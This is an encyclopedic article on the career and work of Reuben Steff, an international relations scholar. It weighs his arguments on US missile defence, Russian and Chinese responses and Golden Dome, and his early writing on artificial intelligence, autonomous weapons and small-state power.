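# Reuben Steff: career and work on missile defence, deterrence and artificial intelligence

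## Education, posts and the ideas Steff works with

Reuben Steff is a scholar of international relations who works on nuclear deterrence, missile defence, the military uses of artificial intelligence, and the foreign policies of New Zealand and the United States. He is an assistant professor at Mendel University in Brno, Czech Republic, where he teaches geopolitics, international relations and international security, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Reuben Steff* page. He spent most of his earlier academic career at the University of Waikato in Hamilton, New Zealand, where he is still a research associate.

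Steff first wrote about ballistic missile defence (BMD), systems meant to detect and destroy ballistic missiles before they reach their targets, and about whether the American version makes anyone safer. In 2018 he began publishing on artificial intelligence and how it might affect the balance of power, the distribution of military and economic strength among states. More recently he has written mostly about New Zealand and how a small country should handle the rivalry between the United States and China.

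### Otago and the foreign ministry

Steff described how he became an academic in *Academic Spotlight*, a late 2020 interview with the New Zealand defence magazine Line of Defence. He traced his interest in world affairs to his parents. His father, an American, took a steady interest in events outside the country, and both parents were willing to question accepted opinion. Steff said he stays in the job because he enjoys taking a dense topic apart, finding the gaps in it and writing about them.

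He spent nine years at the University of Otago in Dunedin, earning a master's degree in international studies and then, in 2012, a doctorate. In his thesis, *Deterrence, Global Security and the Long Road* (Steff, 2012), he asked why missile defence had become more prominent in American strategic thinking, and attributed this mainly to causes within the American state. He told the magazine that his doctoral research ran "from 1945 to 2014", which can't be right for a thesis finished in 2012. His first book, on much the same subject, is usually dated 2014, and he may have confused the two.

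After his doctorate, Steff worked at New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade for two and a half years. Georgetown University's *Reuben Steff* page has the most detail on this period. He first dealt with terrorism and cross-border crime, in the division responsible for international security and disarmament. He then moved to the Strategic Policy Division, where he developed policy and supported the "NZ Inc" agencies, officials' shorthand for the government bodies that pursue New Zealand's interests abroad. If he joined the ministry straight from Otago, he left in 2014 or 2015.

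Steff told Line of Defence that the ministry gave him a view of the "real world" of international relations and a better understanding of how theory connects to practice. That is plausible, and many theorists of deterrence have less practical experience. But his biographies describe the job only in general terms and name no policy that he drafted. They are evidence that he saw policymaking from the inside, but not enough to judge whether he influenced it.

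### Waikato and Georgetown

Steff said an academic job "then opened up" at Waikato and he was lucky enough to get it. It is uncertain what year he started, but it can't have been before about the middle of 2014, because he spent two and a half years at the ministry after his 2012 doctorate. Defsec, the website of the same defence magazine, described him as a lecturer in international relations and global security at Waikato in 2018, when he gave it an interview on whether New Zealand could balance the United States and China and wrote an article on North Korea. *Reuben Steff*, an undated biography on the New Zealand news site The Spinoff, places him in Waikato's Department of Political Science and Public Policy.

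At some point he was also a visiting scholar at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. The university's biography of him is undated too, but it mentions a book from November 2017 as his latest, so it was written no earlier than that. It refers to his Waikato teaching in the future tense, so he may not yet have started there, or he may have been about to return after a period away. His missile defence work was still recent when the biography listed his research topics as New Zealand's position between China and the United States, the current state of nuclear deterrence, and "the implications of artificial intelligence for international security".

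Waikato promoted him to senior lecturer between 2018 and late 2020. He also joined Te Puna Haumaru, the university's New Zealand Institute for Security and Crime Science. He stayed in contact with government, and writes in his biography on the University of Waikato's *Reuben Steff* page that he has taken part in policy development for the foreign ministry, the Ministry of Defence and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. He has also joined "track 2" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between scholars and other private experts from different countries, and "track 1.5" dialogues, which also include serving officials.

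In 2020 Steff told Line of Defence that New Zealand scholars are "loathe to put forward new ideas" about great power tensions, or even to set out clearly where they stand. He had little patience with the constant call for an "independent" foreign policy, a phrase he thought meaningless because everyone understands it differently. He was also critical of the political parties, as foreign policy had barely come up in that year's general election. He wanted money to free scholars for sustained research, and he wanted government agencies to tell academics what research they would find useful. He liked an idea from Wayne Mapp, a former defence minister, for a New Zealand peace research institute modelled on the one in Oslo, if the country wanted to build expertise in mediation.

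In the same interview, Steff gave a reason for the reticence he was complaining about. New Zealand looked mainly to the United States for security and to China for trade. He warned that the more openly it involved itself in their quarrel, the greater the risk that one of them would use its leverage to force a position on New Zealand, and that the other would then retaliate. That seems a good reason for ministers to choose their words carefully, but a much weaker one for professors.

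### The move to Brno

Records differ on Steff's current post, mostly because they date from different times. He was a senior lecturer at Waikato in April 2023, when he gave a guest lecture in Prague hosted by Metropolitan University Prague (*A New Era of Great Power Competition*, 2023). He was still senior lecturer of geopolitics and international relations there on 20 March 2025, when he presented a new book in Auckland (New Zealand Institute of International Affairs, *New Zealand's Geopolitics and the US-China Competition*, 2025). By early 2026 he was at Mendel University, according to the notes to a podcast episode (Acast, *New Zealand's Geopolitics*, 2026). He therefore moved between March 2025 and early 2026, but no exact date has been found.

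Sources disagree on Steff's rank at Mendel. Martin Zubko, who published the podcast, called him a senior lecturer. The notice for a lecture on New Zealand's security in Wellington on 14 October 2026, lectures.nz's *New Zealand's Strategic (in)Security* (2026), lists him as "Assistant Professor of Geopolitics and International Relations", and the Australian Institute of International Affairs gives the same rank. Assistant professor is very likely right, because Mendel uses that title in English, for example on Mendel University's *Department of Social Studies* staff page, whereas senior lecturer is the New Zealand rank that Steff had held for years. The podcast biography also shares much of its wording with the older Waikato one, so the old rank may have been copied with the text.

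In June 2026, Steff's University of Waikato profile listed one current appointment, research associate at the security institute, but its biography still called him a senior lecturer. The biography is almost certainly out of date, since it lists four books and his fifth appeared in 2025. The *Reuben Steff* page of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists the same four books and the same old post, presumably because it is out of date too. The research associate post also explains why *Distance can no longer be NZ's defence strategy* (Steff, 2026), an article of 30 June, could appear under a Waikato affiliation months after he had begun working in Brno.

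### The books

Biographies usually call Steff the author of four or five books, including one he wrote with a colleague and another he edited.

| Year | Title | Publisher | Steff's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | *Strategic Thinking, Deterrence and the US Ballistic Missile Defense Project: From Truman to Obama* | Now listed by Routledge | Author |
| 2017 | *Security at a Price: The International Politics of US Ballistic Missile Defense* | Rowman & Littlefield | Author, with Nicholas Khoo |
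| 2020 | *US Foreign Policy in the Age of Trump: Drivers, Strategy and Tactics* | Routledge | Author |
| 2020 | *Emerging Technologies and International Security: Machines, the State, and War* | Routledge | Editor, with Joe Burton and Simona Soare |
| 2025 | *New Zealand's Geopolitics and the US-China Competition* | Palgrave Macmillan | Author |

Some sources date the books differently. Waikato and Georgetown date the first book to 2014, and some listings give 2016. The two 2020 books are often dated 2021, as the Trump book was in the notice for the Auckland talk.

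Steff told Line of Defence that in his Trump book he tried to look past the noise of the presidency and explain its foreign policy at several levels: the president's long-standing convictions, his hard-line negotiating tactics and deliberate unpredictability, and a strategy of great power competition. He saw the strategy as a response to a new "multipolar" world, one with several great powers. Only a few years earlier, his Georgetown biography had placed his missile defence research in a "unipolar system", in which one state is far stronger than any other.

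In the same interview, Steff predicted that Joe Biden, who was about to take office, would not fundamentally change the American course on China. He thought Biden might well oppose Beijing with more focus than Trump had, because Biden cared about spreading democracy and Trump did not. This forecast held up well. Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods and held a promised Summit for Democracy in December 2021. Steff also placed Biden near the neoconservative wing of American foreign policy, which wants to use US power to promote American values. That description fits less well with Biden's withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021.

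### Deterrence, balancing and realism

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring the attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. Under the ABM Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation and had good reason not to strike first.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they arm in response. For example, a country might install interceptors against a small enemy's few missiles, and a larger rival might then build more missiles to be sure enough would get through.

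States can balance against a stronger state in two ways. Hard balancing is military. It is internal when a state builds up its own arms, as the Soviet Union did when it built an atomic bomb to offset the American one, and external when a state forms alliances, as France did with Russia in the 1890s against Germany. Soft balancing uses diplomatic, legal or economic means without an arms build-up, as when France, Germany and Russia opposed United Nations backing for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Steff sometimes uses "balance" more broadly. In 2020 he spoke of the United States moving to "balance China's military rise" with new spending on its forces in Asia, although the United States was still stronger than China.

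Realists hold that states compete for security because no world government protects them. Neorealism is the theory that the distribution of power among states is the main cause of how they behave. On this view, the United States and the Soviet Union would have become rivals after 1945 whatever their ideologies, because each was the only state able to threaten the other. Neoclassical realists argue that international pressures affect policy only through domestic politics and leaders' beliefs. In the 1930s, for example, British governments could see Germany rearming but armed slowly, partly because the Treasury feared for the economy and ministers hoped for a settlement. A neorealist would start explaining the US missile shield with the threats abroad, while a neoclassical realist would also examine who in Washington wanted it and why.

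## The case that US missile defence made America less secure

### Why Washington built a shield

In his doctoral thesis, Steff traced the domestic causes of the American missile shield by describing a long contest between two camps of strategists. The Arms Control School wanted to ban missile defences because it held that security depended on each superpower accepting that the other could destroy it. The Nuclear Warfighters thought defences were morally and strategically necessary, and rejected deliberately leaving the country exposed.

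The Arms Control School seemed to have won in 1972, when the superpowers signed the ABM Treaty. But in 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a missile shield based partly in space. Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act in 1999. George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty in 2002 and began installing interceptors in Alaska and California two years later. In his 2013 book, *Strategic Thinking, Deterrence and the US Ballistic Missile Defense Project*, Steff put the turning point before Bush, in the late 1990s, when missile defence became a legitimate policy in Washington.

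Bush's officials said they needed the system because the leaders of "rogue states" such as North Korea might be too irrational to deter. Steff found this unconvincing. He denied that "objective external realities" had driven the deployment, and judged that the system had brought only modest gains against the states it was meant to counter.

In the 2013 book, Steff used neoclassical realism to explain why a great power would buy something it didn't need. He argued that interest groups and influential people have the most room to push their own policies in a unipolar power, because it has no equal rival to punish its mistakes.

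This explains a good deal, but the thesis went too far in setting aside external realities. North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in August 1998, less than a year before the National Missile Defense Act became law. It tested a nuclear device in 2006 and an intercontinental missile in 2017. It would be more defensible to argue that the North Korean threat was real, and that domestic politics explains why the United States responded with a national shield instead of continuing to rely on deterrence alone. Steff may have been moving towards this view himself, since the book's last chapter before the conclusion is subtitled "Domestic and Systemic Drivers".

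### Why a defence can look offensive

Steff argues more broadly that missile defence made the United States less safe because of how other states reacted to it. A simple calculation, which is not Steff's, illustrates why they might react.

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear warheads, and an enemy's surprise attack would destroy all but 10. Those 10 are still a terrible enough threat to give the enemy good reason not to attack. If the enemy then installs defences that can stop 8 warheads, only 2 will get through. To land 10 again, the country needs 18 warheads to survive the attack, which means having 180 if one in ten still survives.

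If the country fired all 100 warheads first, the same defences would stop only 8, and 92 would arrive. So the interceptors are nearly useless against a full attack but very useful against the warheads that survive a first strike by the interceptors' owner. A rival may well conclude that the interceptors are part of a plan to strike first, even if no such plan exists.

The figure of 180 depends on the defence stopping at most eight warheads, however many arrive. If it could stop 80% of any attack, the country would need 500. Instead of building more warheads, the country could put missiles on trucks or submarines so that more of them survive, or add decoys and manoeuvring warheads so that the interceptors miss.

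How much this mattered in practice depended on the size of the rival's arsenal. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and it would probably fire several at each warhead. Russia had well over a thousand deployed strategic warheads and could easily overwhelm such a system. China had only about twenty missiles able to reach most of the United States when Bush left the ABM Treaty, so it had more reason to worry.

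Russia's concern makes more sense as a fear of what might come later. Bush's 2002 directive on missile defence said the United States would have no "final fixed missile defense architecture" and would keep improving whatever it deployed. Moscow therefore could not treat the first few interceptors as the limit. In work summarised by the Clements Center (2025), Jaganath Sankaran similarly concluded that American reassurances have failed because Russia and China fear a technological surprise and American capabilities keep accumulating.

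### The work with Nicholas Khoo

Steff and Nicholas Khoo, a senior lecturer in politics at the University of Otago, argued that Russia had responded to US missile defence in the Bush years with hard internal balancing. Their article appeared in the Journal of Strategic Studies while Steff was an analyst at the foreign ministry, and it included a note that the views were not the ministry's.

They argued from evidence that Russia had fielded new nuclear and conventional weapons with countermeasures to missile defence and had changed its military doctrine. On the weapons, they cited Vladimir Putin's 2006 address to parliament, in which he promised manoeuvrable warheads with "an unpredictable flight trajectory" and said Russia already had ways to get past anti-missile systems. They also noted that Russia restarted long-range bomber patrols in 2007, the year Putin attacked American missile defence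 plans at the Munich security conference.

Putin's first response had been much milder. He called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia's security, and for a time he cooperated with Washington over Afghanistan. Relations worsened when the Bush administration planned a third interceptor site in Poland, officially to stop Iranian missiles. Poland's foreign minister later said that his country wasn't really worried about those missiles, which probably didn't reassure Moscow.

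Barack Obama cancelled Bush's version of the Polish site in 2009, so his presidency is a useful test of whether Bush's particular plans caused the trouble. In *This program will not be a threat to them*, Khoo and Steff (2014) concluded that they did not. Obama changed the schedule and favoured different systems but stayed committed to missile defence, and they found that both Russia and China were balancing against the United States in nuclear weapons.

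Khoo and Steff extended the argument in their 2017 book, *Security at a Price*. They examined North Korea and Iran as well as Russia and China, and concluded that American policy had eroded the security of both the United States and its allies. They also asked why some states cooperate with American missile defence while others resist it.

An ally that hosts US missile defences can face retaliation, as South Korea did. When the United States deployed a missile defence battery there in 2017, citing North Korea, China objected that the radar could see into Chinese territory. It then restricted group tourism to South Korea and put pressure on South Korean businesses. The 2021 working paper *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship* raises another risk, that competition between missiles and defences could weaken the nuclear arsenals of NATO's European members. Britain and France have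 small forces, which would be less effective if Russia built large defences of its own. But South Korea and Japan are within range of North Korean missiles and have chosen to buy interceptors, so their governments evidently think the protection has some value.

The argument is harder to make for North Korea and Iran. Zhang Baohui, a political scientist in Hong Kong, endorsed *Security at a Price* and named North Korea's nuclear ambition as an example of missile defence leaving the United States less secure. But North Korea had been working towards a bomb since well before Bush deployed any missile defences. It wanted one partly because it faced far stronger American and South Korean forces, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq gave it another reason. American interceptors may have encouraged it to build more missiles, but it very probably would have built nuclear weapons without them.

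Steff used neoclassical realism in his 2013 book to explain why one government built the system, whereas he and Khoo used neorealism in their 2017 book to explain why several very different governments reacted to it. The change of question partly accounts for the change of theory, but together the two books treat the countries unevenly. They attribute American policy to lobbying and ideology, and Russian policy to the balance of power. Yet Russia also has generals and arms manufacturers, and its leaders have often found an American threat useful when they wanted money for the armed forces.

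### Was it balancing?

The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued that no real balancing against the United States took place after the Cold War. In their view, the American lead was so large that trying to close it would have cost too much and probably failed. States still opposed the United States, but usually for ordinary reasons such as money, regional security or domestic politics. For example, Russia sold advanced weapons to China in the 1990s largely because its arms factories had lost their customers at home.

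Part of this dispute is about the definition of hard balancing, and Steff and Khoo acknowledged that theirs was broader than the standard one. If a state balances whenever it builds weapons to offset a particular American military advantage, then Russia clearly did. Brooks and Wohlforth could accept every fact about the new Russian warheads and reply that Russia was only keeping its ability to retaliate, which did not reduce America's overall lead.

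Russia's deployed strategic arsenal shrank during the Bush years, and Moscow signed treaties limiting it in 2002 and 2010. This counts against the claim in the 2013 book that reactions to missile defence had shifted the international balance of power. It doesn't refute Steff and Khoo's argument, though, because an arsenal can become better at getting past defences while it gets smaller.

Korolev (2017), in *Theories of Non-Balancing and Russia's Foreign Policy*, took a position between the two that seems the most sensible. He listed six conditions that would together rule out balancing and found that the world met only one. He therefore counted Putin's foreign policy as hard balancing, while agreeing that the United States remained the only military superpower.

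### Raymond Omara's review

The most damaging criticism of the 2013 book came from Raymond Omara, a US Air Force colonel, in Strategic Studies Quarterly. He thought Steff understood deterrence and realist theory and had written a useful primer, but had failed to make his main case.

Omara's chief objection was that Steff credited one technology with far too much influence over world politics. After the Soviet collapse, Russia's economy fell apart and its conventional forces decayed, so it relied on nuclear weapons to remain a great power. Omara argued that Russia would have wanted to modernise those weapons whatever the United States did about missile defence. He similarly attributed China's military modernisation, which had started in the 1990s, to Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq in which American forces showed how fast and precise conventional war had become.

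Omara also criticised Steff for taking much of his evidence on Russian and Chinese strategic thought from news aggregation websites. He thought Steff had failed to separate nonproliferation (keeping states from getting nuclear weapons) from counterproliferation (usually military measures against those weapons), a serious flaw because Steff's account of Bush's decision rested on the contrast. Omara found disordered footnotes and unclear references, and concluded that the book was a barely revised dissertation, "not a work that is ready for print". He blamed the publisher for most of that.

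Independent research supports the view that Russia was reacting to more than interceptors. Mezey, in *Russian and Chinese strategic missile defense* (2024), traced Russian doctrine since 1991 to Russia's observation of American air campaigns. Russian planners expect a massed attack by aircraft and missiles that would incapacitate the country's leaders. Russia can hardly object to missile defences in principle, because it has its own, with 68 interceptors around Moscow, although they are small. In 1985 a Soviet official expected the Moscow system, which had not yet been deployed, to stop only one or two modern intercontinental missiles.

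### Evidence that could settle it

Steff and Omara would both expect Russia to modernise its nuclear forces, so the fact that it did doesn't help to choose between them. The kinds of weapons Russia built, and when it changed its plans, are more useful evidence.

Ordinary nuclear weapons are enough for a country that wants prestige or needs to make up for a weak army. It has much less reason to pay for a warhead that swerves on its way down unless it expects someone to shoot at it. In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, which he said were a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They included Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres at very high speed, and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that avoids missile defences by travelling under water. Soviet engineers had begun work on Avangard's predecessor in the 1980s, when they were worried about Reagan's missile defence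 programme. Bush is therefore less to blame for Avangard, but missile defence is still the reason it was developed.

The timing of events also supports Steff's claim that Russia had been willing to reduce its nuclear forces, which Omara found especially hard to accept. In the summer of 2000, the chief of Russia's General Staff wanted to cut the land-based missile force steeply and spend more on conventional troops. In June 2002, one day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. It then kept heavy missiles that START II would have required it to scrap. Keeping old missiles also saved money, which must have appealed to a poor country, but Moscow had tied START II to the ABM Treaty well before then.

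The changes in doctrine, by contrast, fit Omara's explanation better. Russia adopted a new national security concept in January 2000 and a new military doctrine that April, with provisions for limited use of nuclear weapons. Officials had drafted the doctrine under Boris Yeltsin, and Bush was not yet president. The American missile defence law of 1999 may have had some influence, but NATO had just bombed Yugoslavia over Russian objections, and Russia could not have countered that kind of campaign with conventional forces. Threatening to use a few nuclear weapons early can make up for a weak army, but it does not help warheads get past interceptors.

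Desert Storm explains China's investment in precise conventional weapons much better than it explains its nuclear forces. *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship* (Zhao and Stefanovich, 2023) found that China sees missile defence as a greater potential threat to its nuclear deterrent than other American military capabilities. In 2021 China was building hundreds of new missile silos, and it tested a glider that first went into orbit. Such a weapon could approach the United States from directions that American radars cover poorly. China may want a larger arsenal for other reasons, including a possible war over Taiwan, so missile defence probably explains the design of the new weapons better than their number.

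Omara's criticism of the sourcing is fair, and it weakens what Steff wrote about Russian and Chinese thinking. It matters less for what he wrote about the weapons, since other governments can watch missile tests.

None of this proves that the United States ended up less secure. Russia could already destroy it before 2002, and a warhead that can dodge interceptors adds little to that danger. The real harm was to arms control, and missile defence may also have led China to build a larger arsenal. That harm has to be weighed against whatever protection the interceptors give against North Korea. This protection has become more valuable since Steff called the gains modest. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) makes this case, citing North Korea's growing arsenal and mobile intercontinental missiles, and advances in Russia, China and potentially Iran. Steff and Khoo would reply that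 some of those missiles exist because of the defences. They have good evidence of this for Russia and China, but rather little for North Korea.

### Golden Dome

Donald Trump's plan for a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, is a new test of the argument. Earlier presidents could say that their systems were too small to threaten Russia or China, but Trump ordered a defence against missiles from any enemy, including those two. In *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, Liang (2025) reported that Trump promised it within three years for $175 billion, with interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbital interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, and those estimates came from older plans for stopping only one or two North Korean missiles.

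China and Russia had complained briefly about American missile defence in earlier joint statements, including one in 2019, but they went into much more detail in May 2025. They warned that an attacker could strike first with precise conventional weapons, or a mixture of conventional and nuclear ones, and then use its defences to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, 2025). The warhead calculation uses the same reasoning. The two countries also said that such plans create serious obstacles to nuclear arms control talks.

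Russia and China repeated the objection in May 2026, calling Golden Dome "an obvious threat to strategic stability", Internazionale reported in *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* (2026). Wang noted in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability* that the statement came only days after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that was supposed to steady relations. Such statements are easy to make, and both governments would probably object to any American system, but they describe the danger as one would expect from Steff and Khoo's argument.

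Washington has since given the first phase a narrower purpose. It is meant to deter an attack aimed at killing American leaders and a limited strike by a rogue state, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026) and the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Even a small first phase may cause alarm, because Bush's system also started small and Russia worried about what would follow. The narrower aim hasn't satisfied American critics. Lamb and Grego (2026) still condemned the plan in November in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*.

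According to a December 2026 report on the Ukrainian site vlasti.net, in late October 2026 China tested an orbital weapon that can attack another satellite with a missile or other projectile, and the Pentagon later confirmed the test. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) connected the test with the US plan for a missile shield. The connection makes military sense because such a weapon might destroy interceptors in orbit. But China had already shot down one of its own satellites in 2007, and it probably began work on the new weapon before Trump announced Golden Dome. The test is therefore much stronger evidence that China could counter a shield in space than that the shield caused it to try.

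## The move to artificial intelligence and the people Steff worked with

Steff took up AI in April 2018, five months after *Security at a Price* came out, while continuing to study nuclear weapons. He spoke about North Korea at a Massey University conference, which the university's *Nukes to cyber war* (2018) dates to the first week of that month. According to Defsec's *Reflections on the Second National Security Conference*, he asked what the nuclear talks between Pyongyang and Washington meant for New Zealand, given worsening relations between the United States and China. He also spent a week that month in Washington, D.C., researching "emerging technologies", his term for a group that includes AI, robotics and quantum computing.

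### A week in Washington

Steff wrote up the trip in *Emerging Technologies* (2018), a post on his blog, The Kiwi Strategist. He called it a "brain dump", but it contains most of the ideas he published over the next two years. He compared AI with nuclear weapons "80 years ago", as a technology so important that no major state could risk being left behind. Eighty years earlier was 1938, when chemists in Berlin first split the uranium atom and nobody had yet built a nuclear weapon.

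Steff came home thinking that the United States was poorly organised for AI. China had published a national AI plan in 2017 and aimed to lead the world by 2030, but nobody in Washington had the authority to set an AI strategy across all departments. He wrote that China could act "like a symphony" and that the Americans would probably need a shock like the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 before they united government and business in a single effort. The US government did start to organise without such a shock. The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, and Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, though neither was the national effort Steff had in mind.

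His claims about quantum computing were much weaker. He thought a working quantum computer might let its owner read all the data on the planet and instantly find every enemy submarine, missile silo and bomber. A quantum computer could break some widely used encryption, but its owner would still have to intercept the messages first, and it would be little help in finding a submarine that stays silent.

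### What missile defence and AI have in common

Steff seems never to have explained publicly why he added AI to his subjects. When Line of Defence asked him in 2020 how he became an academic, he didn't mention AI. He came closest to an explanation in the 2018 blog post, where he wrote that competition between the United States and China was already a major focus of his research, and that most people expected emerging technologies to decide which country prevailed. By that account, his interest in AI came from his work on that competition and had little to do with missile defence.

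The link to missile defence is therefore an inference, based on the fact that both subjects raise questions about how a new technology shifts the balance of power and how rivals respond. Both technologies also threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Missile defence threatens the surviving warheads in flight, and better tracking would threaten them while they are still hidden. An enemy that could find and destroy them all before launch would hardly need interceptors. Steff's worry about finding submarines is the same worry about retaliation that he raises throughout his missile books, although he didn't mention missile defence in the post.

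Analysts of missile defence can count interceptors and watch whether Russia tests warheads that evade them. In 2018 they could observe little comparable about military AI, so Steff had to rely much more on forecasts and on what experts told him. Omara had already accused him of overrating the influence of missile defence, and Steff was now making larger claims about AI with less evidence.

### Could a small country buy its way in?

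Steff gave differing views on whether New Zealand would be able to get AI. In the blog post he warned that if its main security and trade partners fell out, access to high technology might be limited to states that supported one side. He was more optimistic a few weeks later in Asia Media Centre's *Winner of AI race will determine leader of 21st century* (2018), an interview published on 1 June, where he said AI would be "readily available for purchase almost immediately on the international market".

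Steff was optimistic because software doesn't need shipping, whereas in earlier industrial revolutions New Zealand had to import machinery over vast distances. Some of the most innovative American AI companies also had only a few staff. He thought New Zealand could become a world leader in applying AI if it attracted talent from overseas and invested in research. He added that New Zealanders might have to decide whether to give up some privacy for greater prosperity, because personal data was the most valuable input for AI.

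This was a reasonable view of applications in 2018, but it was less convincing for the most advanced systems, which already depended on specialised chips and large computing budgets. A team of five could write a clever program but would usually run it on another company's computers.

### The 2018 paper with Joe Burton

Steff developed these ideas with Joe Burton, then a senior lecturer at Waikato. The Australian Council of Learned Academies was preparing a study of AI, and they wrote a short paper on what AI meant for New Zealand's armed forces, police and emergency services. In *Defence, Security and Emergency Response*, Steff and Burton (2018) expected AI to affect almost everything the New Zealand Defence Force did, from repairing vehicles to commanding troops.

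One problem Steff and Burton raised was the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with little or no human control. They thought moral objections to these weapons might not last. If AI came to outperform people at complex military tasks and a rival deployed it, any state that refused to do so would be at a disadvantage. They pointed out that crossbows, submarines and bombers had all met moral objections before armed forces widely adopted them.

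That is the security dilemma applied to software, and the mechanism is plausible. But the paper's historical examples are all weapons that came into wide use. In his blog post, Steff had mentioned the fairly successful effort to ban chemical weapons, which many armies had used and could easily have kept. The United States had also restrained itself less than the paper claimed, so there was less of a moral barrier to wear down. Steff and Burton wrote that American regulations prevented the deployment of fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's 2012 directive required senior officials to review such weapons and did not prohibit them.

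They were more hopeful about swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another. A single soldier might command a fleet of cheap drones able to overwhelm a much more expensive system. To use invented prices, if a drone costs $20,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $1 million, the attacker can send 50 drones for the price of one interception. Russia can overwhelm American missile defences partly for the same reason.

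Steff and Burton concluded that such weapons could give small states "great deterrent capabilities". A small state would threaten to make an attack fail or not be worthwhile, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens the attacker's cities with destruction. Steff was still interested in the idea in 2020, when he told Line of Defence that New Zealand might eventually want an independent way to deter larger powers from blackmailing it.

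The war in Ukraine offers some support. Ukraine had almost no navy left after Russia invaded in 2022, yet it used sea drones and missiles to drive much of the Russian fleet out of its main base in Crimea. People steered most of those drones remotely, whereas the 2018 paper described an autonomous swarm. Cheap drones can help a weaker country fight, but a larger country can buy more of them, and Russia also learned to build them in very large numbers. Ukraine's new weapons came too late to deter the invasion.

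### Power without population

The paper's boldest claim was that AI might "decouple national power from population base and economic size". If machines did more of the fighting and the work, a country would need fewer people to be strong. Its influence would then depend more on the quality of its networks, sensors, data and scientists. Steff and Burton thought this would favour small states that were "high tech and high capital", and that an AI-enabled force might make up for difficulty finding recruits.

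Steff had heard this argument from more than one expert in Washington, and others were making similar ones. In *Artificial intelligence, international competition, and the balance of power*, a source for the paper, Horowitz (2018) reasoned that if commercial companies drove progress and military algorithms resembled civilian ones, armed forces around the world would get them sooner, and the leader would find it hard to stay ahead. That August, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (2018) made a related case for middle powers such as Singapore and South Korea, which are prosperous but have fairly small populations.

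Steff and Burton also argued that the states that win technological revolutions are those that use a technology best, not necessarily those that get it first. Britain developed the aircraft carrier in 1918 and meant to use its planes as spotters, but Japan and the United States turned carriers into mobile airfields. The example supports their argument but is a poor one for New Zealand, because Japan and the United States had the shipyards and money to build whole fleets.

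Steff and Burton doubted whether New Zealand was ready. Its position in the Global Innovation Index had fallen from 13th in 2012 to 22nd in 2018, and the government's 2018 defence policy statement mentioned AI only once. Neither fact is strong evidence. The index covers innovation in general, and 22nd out of 126 economies is still a respectable position. The government had also already noticed the danger that most concerned Steff and Burton. In a passage of the policy statement that they quoted in a footnote, officials warned that autonomous systems and other advanced technologies would make it harder to work with sophisticated partners.

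That danger was a loss of interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to communicate and operate together. New Zealand could fall behind if it adopted AI late or if important countries restricted access to it. Steff and Burton wanted the foreign ministry to use trade agreements and careful diplomacy to guarantee access to the best software. They thought New Zealand might have to rethink its vital national interests. They also suggested that the country specialise in a few forms of AI useful to its allies, so that it would remain a valuable partner.

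This is in tension with their optimism about cheap technology, but the two can be reconciled. A small country might be able to buy drones from many suppliers but still need American permission to connect them to an American command network. Access to such systems has turned out to depend heavily on a country's relationships, and Steff's later argument about New Zealand's allies is based on this.

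Steff and Burton gave fair attention to reasons for going slowly with AI. Algorithms fail in ways people don't expect, and users often can't see how an algorithm reaches a decision. In policing, they described a feedback loop in which a department sends more officers to one area, the officers record more crime there, and the system then recommends sending still more. They still recommended a national AI strategy and a government agency to oversee AI in security, defence and emergency response.

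New Zealand got its national AI strategy in 2025, but with a different emphasis. In the foreword to *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the business ministry (MBIE), the minister presented AI mainly as a source of productivity and private investment. The defence ministry has also given the subject much more than a single mention. In *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Majumdar described a ministry briefing on how emerging technologies might affect New Zealand's forces after 2035.

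### From the Waikato Dialogue to a book

Later in 2018 Steff helped organise and spoke at the Waikato Dialogue, a symposium on what disruptive technologies meant for international security and New Zealand. RNZ (2018), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, reported his view that the country's military was not prepared for how fast it would have to change to adopt AI.

Some chapters of the 2020 book that Steff edited with Burton and Simona Soare began as talks at the symposium. Weijers (2018) presented *“Just wrong,” “disgusting,” “grotesque,” “offensive”*, a paper on public rejection of potentially life-saving technologies that became the last numbered chapter. Hoverd's talk, *Technological Threat Attribution, Trust and Confidence, and the Contestability of National Security*, also became a chapter. It was about governments that ask citizens to believe in cyber threats while keeping the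 evidence secret.

Steff, Burton and Soare gathered 18 contributors for *Emerging Technologies and International Security* (2021) and divided the chapters among three levels of analysis. They adapted these levels from Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, whose *Man, the State, and War* (1959) sorted the causes of war into human nature, the character of states and the structure of the international system. The book's subtitle, *Machines, the State, and War*, plays on Waltz's title.

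- The international system: how technology affects the balance of power, and whether states can avoid accidental wars involving autonomous weapons.
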